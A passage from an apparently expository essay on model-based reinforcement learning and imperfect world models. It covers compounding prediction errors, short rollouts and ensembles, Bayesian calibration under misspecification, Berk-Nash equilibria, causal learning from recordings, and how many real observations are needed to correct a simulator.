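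It does not follow that every model is dangerous, because the two policies may differ by a negligible amount. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also sets a tolerance τ. A misranking counts only if the model prefers the wrong policy by more than τ and the right one is better in reality by more than τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such misranking can occur while the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

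$$H = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2}$$

where δ is half the largest one-step error in the lemma's sense. If that error is 0.01 and the tolerance is 1, the safe horizon is 15 steps. A discount of 0.9, with its ten effective steps, falls within it, and a discount of 0.99 does not. To make 100 steps safe at the same tolerance, the model's one-step error would have to be 49 times smaller.

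### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest remedy is to predict fewer steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a descendant of Dyna. MBPO stores the states it has visited in the real environment, then repeatedly picks one at random and follows its current policy in the model for *k* steps. This produces a large amount of practice, all within *k* steps of a real observation.

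Janner and colleagues' first theoretical bound was so pessimistic that it favored *k* = 0, which means not using the model at all. It assumed that the model's error would rise steeply as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. When they measured the error, it rose more slowly than the bound assumed, and more slowly still when the model was trained on more data. With the measured values, the bound favored short rollouts.

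The tests of MBPO used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that stood in for the real world. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the simulator to match the score that SAC, the same learning method without a model, reached after 3 million. A one-legged hopper learned from the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement and a two-legged walker from 40 minutes. SAC learned only slightly faster when it made as many updates per step as MBPO, so the benefit came mostly from the model rather than from extra computing.

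On the hopper, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn well. The policy's score in the model closely followed its score in the simulator, so there was little sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

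Short rollouts leave out any consequences that come after they end. To account for those, the program relies on a learned estimate of future reward, like the Q values in Dyna, and that estimate can be wrong too.

Even a one-step rollout can be too long. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO with one-step rollouts on two sets of tasks that use the same physics simulator. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, it did at least as well as SAC. With the same settings, it never improved on a random policy in six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. SAC learned all six. MBPO differs from SAC only in practicing with the model, so that practice must have caused the failure.

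Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as a percentage of the true next observation and reward. It settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks and above 25% on the six tasks where the method failed. On the hopping tasks among those six, it exceeded 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero. None of the several recent fixes they tried consistently closed the gap. A second Dyna-style method with a quite different design failed on the same six tasks. Another, DreamerV3, is among the most sample-efficient methods on this suite, so not every learned model has this problem.

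### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

MBPO also uses an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same records with different random starting points and samples of the data. Where there are plenty of data, the models should agree. Elsewhere each has to guess, and the guesses usually differ. For *N* models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines their disagreement as the average squared distance from the mean prediction:

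$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\rVert^2$$

Suppose five models predict that a push at the middle of the box will move it 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 cm. The mean is 50 and the variance, which measures how much the predictions differ, is 0.4. For a push at the corner, they predict 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 cm. The mean is still 50, but the variance is 450, which is a good reason for the robot not to rely on that mean. Training five models takes about five times as much compute as training one. The five predictions can also be close together but wrong, for example if all the models use an equation that leaves out the carpet.

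A program can use the disagreement between models in opposite ways. Zidan and colleagues describe Plan2Explore, a method that rewards the agent for going where the models disagree, so that it collects the data they lack. MOPO, which learns from a fixed set of records, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from every predicted reward, which discourages the policy from relying on uncertain predictions.

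Such pessimism can rule out good actions because nobody has tried them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. All the recorded plays are on the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the second, so a program that heavily penalizes uncertainty never plays it, even if it would pay out every time. A program without the penalty tries the second machine for a while and then keeps to whichever pays more. If the second pays less, the program loses a little during the trial.

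Uncertainty is also a poor guide to danger in some settings. In Wang's arena, the robot collided in 26% of runs when the planner ignored the ensemble's disagreement. The collision rate rose to 30% with a moderate penalty for disagreement and to 34% with a heavy one. The penalty steered the robot toward places where its motion was easy to predict, and some of these were close to obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and collisions was only about 0.1.

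Penalizing plans that the model predicted would bring the robot close to an obstacle cut collisions to 1%, a far better result than penalizing the model's uncertainty. The model was therefore good enough for the task, and its uncertainty was the wrong thing to penalize. When the planner instead used a small network trained on records of past collisions, the collision rate was 14%. These results come from one simple simulated task in which the robot could not see everything around it. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent observes the full state and the motion is smooth.

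### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The eight-step function, for example, takes the current state and a list of eight actions and predicts the final state directly. The program still uses the shorter-horizon functions to find the actions the policy would choose along the way, but every prediction starts from the real state.

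In the error bound for an ordinary model, a mistake at the first step counts again at every later step. For an eight-step plan, the main term adds up 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 errors, compared with 7 for the multi-step model, which predicts all eight steps at once. This advantage holds only if learning to predict eight steps at once is not much harder than learning to predict one. That is less certain for longer plans, because the number of possible action lists multiplies with every step. With four actions, there are 65,536 lists of length eight, and any set of records contains only some of them.

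Asadi and colleagues tested plans of up to eight steps on three small control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The multi-step model matched or beat the ordinary model on all three. The multi-step model needs one function for each step in the plan, so training it for eight steps takes eight times the computation, but the total running time never doubled.

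### A recent test of longer rollouts

Ni and colleagues questioned whether rollouts have to be short and plans pessimistic. Their program, NEUBAY, learns from fixed records using an ensemble of 100 models, with no penalty for uncertainty. It continues each rollout until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, which often takes 64 to 512 steps. A normalization step inside each network limits how far a single prediction can move the state. In one test without this step, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps of the rollout.

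They then varied one setting at a time. The table gives average scores on 12 datasets from simulated walking, hopping and running robots, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's. A stricter cutoff makes the rollouts shorter.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| NEUBAY: 100 models, no penalty, loosest cutoff | 80.1 |
| 20 models | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| Small penalty (weight 0.2) | 80.4 |
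| Large penalty (weight 5) | 57.4 |
| Cutoff at the 99.9th percentile of recorded disagreement | 69.6 |
| Cutoff at the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| Cutoff at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |

Shortening the rollouts did the most damage, which seems to contradict the MBPO results. The explanation lies in what the program does at the end of a rollout. It judges an action by the predicted rewards along the way plus a learned estimate *Q* of everything afterward:

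$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_H + \gamma^H Q$$

The estimate *Q* tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. With a discount of 0.99, *Q* is weighted at 90% after a ten-step rollout and 13% after 200 steps, so a long rollout relies more on the model and less on *Q*. MBPO could try the overrated actions in the environment and correct *Q*. NEUBAY could not do this during training, so without a penalty it needed long rollouts to limit the overestimates.

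Pessimism still helps on some data sets. NEUBAY beat the previous best score on 7 of 33 data sets, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. The best pessimistic method averaged 83.6 on the 12 data sets in the table, and on a group of maze tasks the best rival scored 64.9 against NEUBAY's 28.8. On one hopper data set, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY did best when the data came from poor policies or covered a moderately wide range of situations, and it was weaker on narrow data from competent behavior.

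Ni and colleagues also chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each set of records, by running the finished policies in the true environment and keeping the settings that performed best. This is common practice in the field, and the pessimistic methods in the comparison were tuned the same way. The true environment was a simulator, so these trials took only computing time. On a physical robot, each setting tried would have needed its own real test runs, even though the method is meant to learn from old records alone.

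## What happens when a basic assumption is wrong?

The remedies for compounding errors work best when some setting of the model's parameters comes close to the truth. When the model is misspecified, no setting does, and a learner that follows Bayes' rule settles on the closest one available.

On the floor with the strip of carpet, friction readings were near 0.3 for short shoves and 0.7 for long ones. Suppose half the shoves are short, each reading has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the robot compares two candidate values, 0.45 and 0.60. Both are wrong, but 0.45 is closer to the average reading of 0.5, so each new reading multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.45 on average. After 20 readings, the robot typically rates 0.45 as about 1,800 times as likely as 0.60.

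The quantity that decides such contests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average over the observations *y* as they really occur:

$$K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}\right]$$

Q(y) is the true probability of an observation, and Q<sub>θ</sub>(y) is the model's probability for it when its parameter is θ. K is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) sketches why K matters. If θ₁ has a larger K than θ₂, the odds on θ₁ against θ₂ shrink roughly as exp(−t(K(θ₁) − K(θ₂))) after *t* observations. Beliefs therefore concentrate on the values of θ with the smallest K, even if that K is well above zero, as the statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966.

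No value fits the carpeted floor well, but 0.50 fits best. After 100 readings, the update formula gives that estimate a standard deviation of 0.01. If nine in ten shoves had been short, the estimate would have been 0.34, with an equally small standard deviation.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this problem with an example they called the simple machine. It turns effort *x* into work *y*, ideally at a constant rate, so that y = βx. The true rate is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, and the real machine follows

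$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

A researcher who overlooks friction will fit a straight line through the origin and take its slope as the estimate of β. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the results for three ranges of effort, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Number of observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
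| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the true value lies 5 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and 17 standard deviations away after 91. The estimate has barely moved, but the researcher has become much surer of it. In the first column, 31 observations happen to give almost the right answer, and further data move the estimate away from the true value.

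O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.2, at time 2.2. When he fitted a slightly wrong model to 91 observations from before the peak, it predicted a peak of 19.4, at time 5.0. Fitted to observations that extended past the peak, the same model gave a peak of 11.9, but its estimate of the initial heating rate, a physical property with a true value of 10, rose from 10.6 to 12.8. The wider data improved the forecast but worsened this estimate, because the model could fit the peak only with a distorted heating rate.

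### Adding a term for the model's own error

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed that researchers include the model's error in the equation. For the simple machine, an observation *z* becomes

$$z = \beta x + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where ε is measurement noise and δ(x), the discrepancy, is an unknown curve that makes up the difference between the straight line and the real machine. Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves that usually favors smooth ones.

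This repairs predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan's forecast for an effort of 1.5 is accurate and improves with more observations. The estimate of β still misses the true value of 0.65, but its spread is much wider and no longer shrinks around a wrong value. More observations do not help at an effort of 6, because the data stop at 4 and contain no information about the discrepancy beyond that.

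The parameter remains uncertain because the data show only the sum of the two terms. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. A rate of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives that figure, and so does a rate of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17. A researcher can adjust the discrepancy in this way at every level of effort, so both rates can fit every possible observation equally well. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the researcher's prior assumptions about the discrepancy can affect the parameter estimate no matter how much data arrives.

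The missing information has to come from elsewhere. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true rate only after they built in the realistic knowledge that friction loss is zero at zero effort, starts gradually, and grows with effort. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, ask the researcher to specify the average discrepancy that would remain if the parameter were correct. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, the parameter can be determined if this average is fixed in advance, but not if it is left unknown. For a falling ball, a researcher can estimate the average discrepancy from knowledge of air resistance.

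A mathematical constraint can also produce a unique answer, though not necessarily the true one. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Plumlee in which the discrepancy cannot reproduce the effect of changing the parameter. In the simple machine, the straight line is then fitted to as much of the data as possible. For efforts from 0.1 to 4, this gives a slope of 0.565, while the true slope is 0.65. Li and Xiong consider the best-fitting value ideal for a parameter that exists only to tune a model, but often far from the true value of a physical parameter.

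Different kinds of data can also help. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs, or the same output under several operating conditions, because a wrong parameter and a missing mechanism rarely affect them all in the same way. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) tested a related idea on ten simulated individuals. Pooling information about the discrepancy across individuals reduced uncertainty about the physical parameter by 54% when all ten had the same discrepancy, and by 70% when each had a different but related one.

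### A seller who misjudges demand

In the simple machine example, the researcher chose the range of effort in advance. An agent instead uses its model to choose its actions, so a wrong model also affects which data it gets. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a seller who has no costs and can charge either 2 or 10 per unit. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so she makes more at the low price (68 versus 20).

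The seller assumes that average sales at price *x* are *a* − *bx*. The true values are *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, but she is certain that *a* lies between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. If she charges only the low price, 2, she comes to believe that *a* is 40 and *b* is 3. These values predict revenue of 100 at the high price, 10, so she raises her price. If she charges only the high price, all the values she considers possible that fit her sales predict more revenue at the low price, so she lowers her price again. Her behavior can settle only if she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that *a* is 40 and *b* is 3⅓, which makes the two prices look equally good.

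Esponda and Pouzo call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The policy is the best one given the belief, and the belief is the least bad fit to the data that the policy generates. They prove that if such learners' behavior settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to settings where an action changes the next state, as a robot's actions do.

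The seller's data contradict her model, which predicts 6.7 sales at the high price when she actually makes 2. But Bayes' rule only moves belief among the values she has allowed, and none of them fits better. She can't see the error in her average takings either. Her model predicts 66.7 per period, and her actual takings, 68 in 35 periods and 20 in one, have exactly the same average. They match because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted takings cancel. To notice the mistake, she would have to compare predicted and actual sales at each price separately.

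With a different false assumption, even that comparison would not reveal the error. Suppose she is certain that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by only half a unit, and she uses her data only to estimate the overall level of demand. She sells 34 units at a price of 2, so she expects to sell 30 at a price of 10. She raises the price to 10 and sells 2. She lowers her estimate of demand, but she still expects that going back to 2 would gain her only four sales, so she stays at 10. The new sales data eventually outweigh the first trial, and her predictions become exactly right for the one price she charges, even though she earns 20 per period and could earn 68 at a price of 2.

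### Records that cannot show what causes what

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes poor ones. In their model, a student's two performances are independent, so the instructor's comments have no effect. Because extreme results seldom repeat, students usually improve after a poor performance and do worse after a good one. The instructor overlooks this and concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. If she had tossed a coin to choose between praise and criticism, she would have found the same average change after each.

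A robot that learns from recordings can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it studies a skilled operator who checks how slippery the floor is before every shove. He shoves the box at 1.71 m/s on a smooth floor (μ = 0.3) and at 2.42 m/s on a rough one (μ = 0.6), so it always stops at 50 cm. The recordings show speed and distance but not friction. They are equally consistent with a model in which speed has no effect on distance and one in which speed matters a great deal but the operator compensates for the floor. If the robot relied on the first model and shoved the box at 2.42 m/s on the smooth floor, the box would slide one meter.

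A few shoves at random speeds would settle the matter, even though ten million more recordings of the same operator would not. Choosing the speed without regard to the floor breaks the link between them that the operator's skill had created. Observation alone is sometimes enough. If the operator's speed varied by accident and the recordings included friction, those accidental variations would serve as small experiments. Researchers can also sometimes infer the direction of cause and effect from the shape of a relationship and its noise, but only by making assumptions that they may be unable to test with the same recordings.

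### What a capable agent must have learned

Whether an agent needs the right causal model depends on what it has to do. The robot can repeat the operator's work without one as long as the operator chooses the speeds. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must keep making good decisions after changes to the mechanisms around it, such as a new floor or a different way of choosing speeds. They prove that if the agent does nearly as well as the best policy under a large enough set of such changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its reward. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact.

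The proof reconstructs the causal relations from the decisions the agent would make after each change. It assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, that the best decision isn't the same in every situation, and that the decision affects the reward directly, not by altering the other variables that determine the reward. Shoving a box doesn't fit the last condition neatly, because the shove affects the reward by moving the box.

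*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) considers agents whose actions do change the state. It proves that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have learned to predict the results of its actions, and that an observer can extract these predictions from its policy. For example, an observer could give a robot a choice between two goals: in 100 pushes, tip the box over at most ten times, or tip it more than ten times. The robot's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. By varying the threshold of ten, the observer can estimate the probability of tipping that the policy implies. The estimate is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals and fails less often. The result does not apply to agents that only pursue goals one step ahead.

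That theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whose rules stay fixed, and in which it can get from any state to any other. Few real tasks meet those conditions. For example, a robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to the state in which the glass was whole. Neither theorem specifies where the agent's knowledge must come from, so it could come from real trials, a good simulator or a programmer. But if the available recordings fit two causal models that call for different decisions, an agent that succeeds whichever model is true must have had information beyond those recordings.

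### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A system with only one task has no such pressure to learn how the world works. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating many solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

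Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its path. A network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly, but this network's predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that described the predictions, the one they found did not resemble the law of gravity, and it changed with the solar systems in the sample. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb that together predicted orbits well.

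Their general method, called an inductive bias probe, repeats this kind of test with many small artificial data sets. If two inputs describe the same underlying state, a network that uses that state should treat them alike whatever the new task is. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to fail this test. They grouped positions by which moves were legal next, as their training had required, rather than by where the pieces stood.

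*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure on orbits persisted with a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and up to 20 billion tokens (units of training data). That network is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The result is also consistent with the theorems, because the network only had to continue paths that followed the usual laws. Representing gravity would have been more useful if the network had also had to predict orbits after someone doubled the sun's mass.

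### What can a rocket simulator leave out?

Engineers who write a simulator by hand can build in the causal structure themselves, but they have to decide which parts of the world to include. Timothy Lee gives the example of a rocket in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the engineers have to simplify, and to know which simplifications are safe, they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel may slosh in a tank and push the rocket off course, or someone may order a part that cannot stand the heat. If the engineers miss a possible failure when designing the rocket, they can easily miss it when designing the simulator too.

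Lee goes further and argues that anyone who understood these mistakes well enough to simulate them could probably avoid them. That seems too strong. An engineer who knows that fuel sloshes, but not whether it will matter in a particular tank, could find out with a simulator of moving liquids. The simulator can even reveal failures nobody had in mind, as long as they follow from the physics it contains. Lee's argument is much stronger for effects the simulator leaves out. If it treats the fuel as a solid block, the fuel will never slosh, however many launches are simulated, and an AI system that designs rockets in it will have no reason to put baffles in the tank.

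### How to notice a wrong assumption

The simplest check uses data the agent already has. A residual is the difference between an observation and the model's prediction. If the model's form is right, the residuals should look like random noise. If they instead follow a smooth pattern as the test conditions change, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term. In the simple machine, the best line for efforts from 0.1 to 4 has a slope of 0.565. The real machine does 0.05 more work than that line predicts at an effort of 1 and 0.09 less at an effort of 4, so the residuals change from positive to negative.

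Noise can hide such a pattern. Judging by the uncertainties in O'Hagan's table, his measurements have a standard deviation of about 0.25, several times larger than the residuals that matter. He remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curve at all. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) notes that more noise with less discrepancy often fits about as well as the reverse, so an agent that also has to estimate the noise may mistake the pattern for noise. The operator's recordings contain no pattern to find, because the model in which speed has no effect predicts every distance perfectly.

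A deliberate test can be far more informative. At an effort of 3, the straight line and the real machine differ by only 0.001, so another measurement there is almost useless for finding the error. At an effort of 6, the line predicts 3.39 but the machine's actual result is 3.00, a difference larger than the noise. The best tests are often outside the familiar range, where a mistake may also be expensive, as with a rocket. The agent must also be willing to give up its model if the result contradicts it. Esponda and Pouzo's seller tries the high price once every 36 periods on average, but this doesn't help her, because she uses the result only to adjust *a* and *b*.

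An agent can avoid that trap by keeping rival models with different assumptions and comparing how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. When none of the models is true, the comparison uses the existing data as a substitute for the unknown real distribution, which *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* calls one of the method's big limitations. A model can win because it predicts well in the situations the data covers, yet predict worse than a rival in the situations that a new plan will reach.

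Suppose a researcher fits two curved models to the simple machine, one with the correct form and one a parabola, 0.645*x* − 0.0258*x*². The parabola stays within 0.01 of the true curve for every effort up to 4, so with noise of 0.25, the researcher would need an enormous number of measurements in that range to tell the models apart. But at an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, while the parabola predicts 2.6.

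## How many real observations does a correction take?

An agent can notice a large error in its model after a few observations but needs many to notice a small one, such as the parabola's error within the tested range. Finding the right value takes more observations than noticing the error, and learning a whole model from scratch takes far more.

### Noticing an error

Suppose a simulator predicts that a gripper will pick up a part on 90% of attempts, but the true rate is 80%. An engineer who suspects the rate is 80% tracks how many times more likely the results are at that rate than at 90%. Each failure doubles this ratio, because the chance of failure is 20% rather than 10%. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Ten attempts with the expected two failures and eight successes multiply it by about 1.56.

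She stops when the ratio reaches 20. If the simulator were right, the ratio would have at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high, so the risk of a false alarm, δ, is at most 0.05. When the true rate is *q* and the model's rate is *p*, the average number of attempts is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average amount by which the logarithm of the ratio grows with each attempt. For a true rate of 80% and a predicted rate of 90%, it is 0.044, so the engineer needs about 67 attempts. If the true rate were 89%, the error would be a tenth as large, so KL would be only 0.00054 and she would need about 5,500 attempts, roughly 80 times as many.

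The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays constant, which it wouldn't if the gripper's pads were wearing out. It also doesn't account for the last failure usually carrying the ratio past 20, which can add up to 16 attempts to the average of 67. Most importantly, it assumes that the engineer knew which alternative to test. She needs more than 100 attempts if she has to compare 90% with every other possible rate, and about 130 if she must fix the number of attempts in advance and wants to miss a drop to 80% only one time in 20.

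An error is easiest to detect when the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen. If a part can never slip in the simulator, one real slip proves the simulator wrong, but showing that slips are very rare takes a great many trials.

### Measuring the right value

Once the engineer knows that 90% is wrong, she still has to replace it. To estimate a rate *q* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, she needs about

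$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

attempts. Near 80%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 250 attempts and a margin of 1 point takes about 6,100. At one attempt a minute, that is four hours in the first case and more than four days of nonstop work in the second.

The number of trials needed rises just as steeply with precision when an agent has to choose between options. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a known lower bound for this problem. In the worst case, finding an option within ε of the best of K, with at most a δ chance of failure, takes at least on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials. Comparing twenty grips instead of ten doubles that minimum, and halving the acceptable error quadruples it.

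### Learning a whole model from nothing

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, considered an agent that knows the rewards but not how the system responds to its actions. It tries every action in every state equally often, counts what follows, and plans with the observed frequencies as its model. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the following number of observations is enough:

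$$T = \frac{68\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12\,SA}{\delta}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's value estimates for all actions are then within ε of the true values, where an action's value assumes that the agent acts optimally afterward.

The factor SA appears because the agent has to try each combination of state and action separately. The factor 1/ε² comes from the precision required, as it does when measuring a rate. The logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one of the many estimates is badly off. It grows slowly, so with 40 combinations, reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the total by only 43%.

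The remaining factor is the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Earlier proofs had the fourth power because they assumed that chance could change the future reward by the largest possible amount at every step, and added up the errors over the whole horizon. Azar and colleagues showed that chance cannot do this at every step, because the variances along a path must add up to the variance of the total reward, which is limited. At a discount of 0.9, their argument reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

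Suppose the box robot divides the floor into 10 cells and has 4 kinds of push, which makes 40 combinations. At a discount of 0.9, the total reward is at most 10, and we want 95% confidence that every value is accurate to within 0.1. The formula gives 40 × 1,000 / 0.01, or 4 million pushes, if we leave out the constants and the logarithm, and 2.5 billion if we include them.

The robot that had to learn only the friction needed about three shoves, because its equation let it use a shove at one speed to predict the result at any other speed. The robot with the table has no such equation, so it has to learn each cell separately. The bound also assumes that the robot can start from any state it chooses, whereas a real robot would have to carry the box there first.

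Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, brought this line of work up to date. For an agent that decides in advance how often to try each action, they proved that the number of observations needed for a policy within ε of the best is proportional to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

No method can beat simple counting and planning by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The paper that reported this result also reported gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and colleagues published in 2013, and supplied a new lower bound for this kind of sampling.

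However, the constant factor is huge. For the robot with 40 combinations, Zurek and Chen's theorems show that 52 billion observations are enough and that about 260 are necessary. The theory is therefore a poor guide to how many observations a laboratory needs. It is better at predicting how that number changes. In the worst case, doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by eight.

### When the data come from someone else's behavior

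Often an agent has only recordings of what some other policy did. Their value depends on coverage, which theorists measure with a coefficient. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, define it as

$$C^* = \max_{s,a,h} \frac{d^{*}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often the best policy takes action *a* in state *s* at step *h*, and the denominator is how often the recorded policy did. In the bounds, N recordings count as N/C\*. Suppose the best way to turn a box is to push its corner on 20% of steps, but the recorded operator did so on 0.1%. Then C\* is at least 200, and a million recordings count as at most 5,000. If the operator never pushed the corner, C\* is infinite and the recordings count as zero.

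Poor data coverage can get worse as a robot learns. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" in robots that continue training after they leave the simulator. The simulator-trained network that estimates future reward is inaccurate in states that were rare in its training data. If it overrates an action in one of those states, training makes the robot more likely to take that action, which moves it into states that the data cover even less well.

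### Choosing an informative trial

*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces a precise rule for choosing trials to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that the best experiment is the one with the highest expected information. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines the expected information gain as the average reduction in uncertainty about the unknown quantity θ. As *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes, this equals the mutual information between θ and the result *y*, so we can also write it as

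$$\mathrm{EIG} = h(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

where *h* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain result has 0. The first term is how unsure the agent is about the result. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew θ, which is pure noise.

Suppose the robot has a closed toolbox that is equally likely to be evenly loaded or heavy at one end. The robot can push the middle of one side and see whether the toolbox veers, or push near the top and see whether it tips over.

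| | Push the middle | Push near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of veering or tipping, even load | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of veering or tipping, heavy end | 80% | 60% |
| Uncertainty about the result | 0.993 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Part that is noise | 0.595 bits | 0.985 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.397 bits | 0.007 bits |

The robot is equally unsure how each push will turn out, but pushing the middle is expected to give it 54 times as much information. If the toolbox veers when pushed there, the probability of a heavy end rises from 50% to 89%. If it tips over in the other push, the probability rises only to 55%. A robot that simply chose the trial with the least predictable result would have no reason to prefer either push.

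The same measure shows why repetition is a poor teacher. With the box robot's starting uncertainty of 0.20 and reading error of 0.10, *n* readings on one floor provide

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + n\,\frac{0.20^2}{0.10^2}\right)$$

bits. One shove provides 1.16 bits, and a million shoves on the same floor provide 11.0. One shove on each of ten unrelated floors provides 11.6. Ten shoves can thus teach the robot more than a million, provided it will have to work on all ten floors. If it will only ever work on the first, the shoves on the other nine are wasted.

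The agent has to use a model to calculate the expected gain from a test, so if the model leaves out the carpet, the agent will undervalue a test for carpet. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses real data to look for such errors. It trains a second network to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the agent then collects more data where the simulator gets the dynamics or the rewards wrong.

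### How much does an imperfect simulator save?

Most engineers start with some model of the system. If a physics simulator is right about everything except the friction of the floor, the robot needs real data only for the friction. Two recent methods extend this idea beyond single parameters. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that the dynamics of the source and target systems differ in only a few places, so the agent needs real data mainly for those differences. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) combines data from related tasks with a correction learned from the target task. Its bounds depend on how complicated the correction is, provided the correction is simpler than the full problem.

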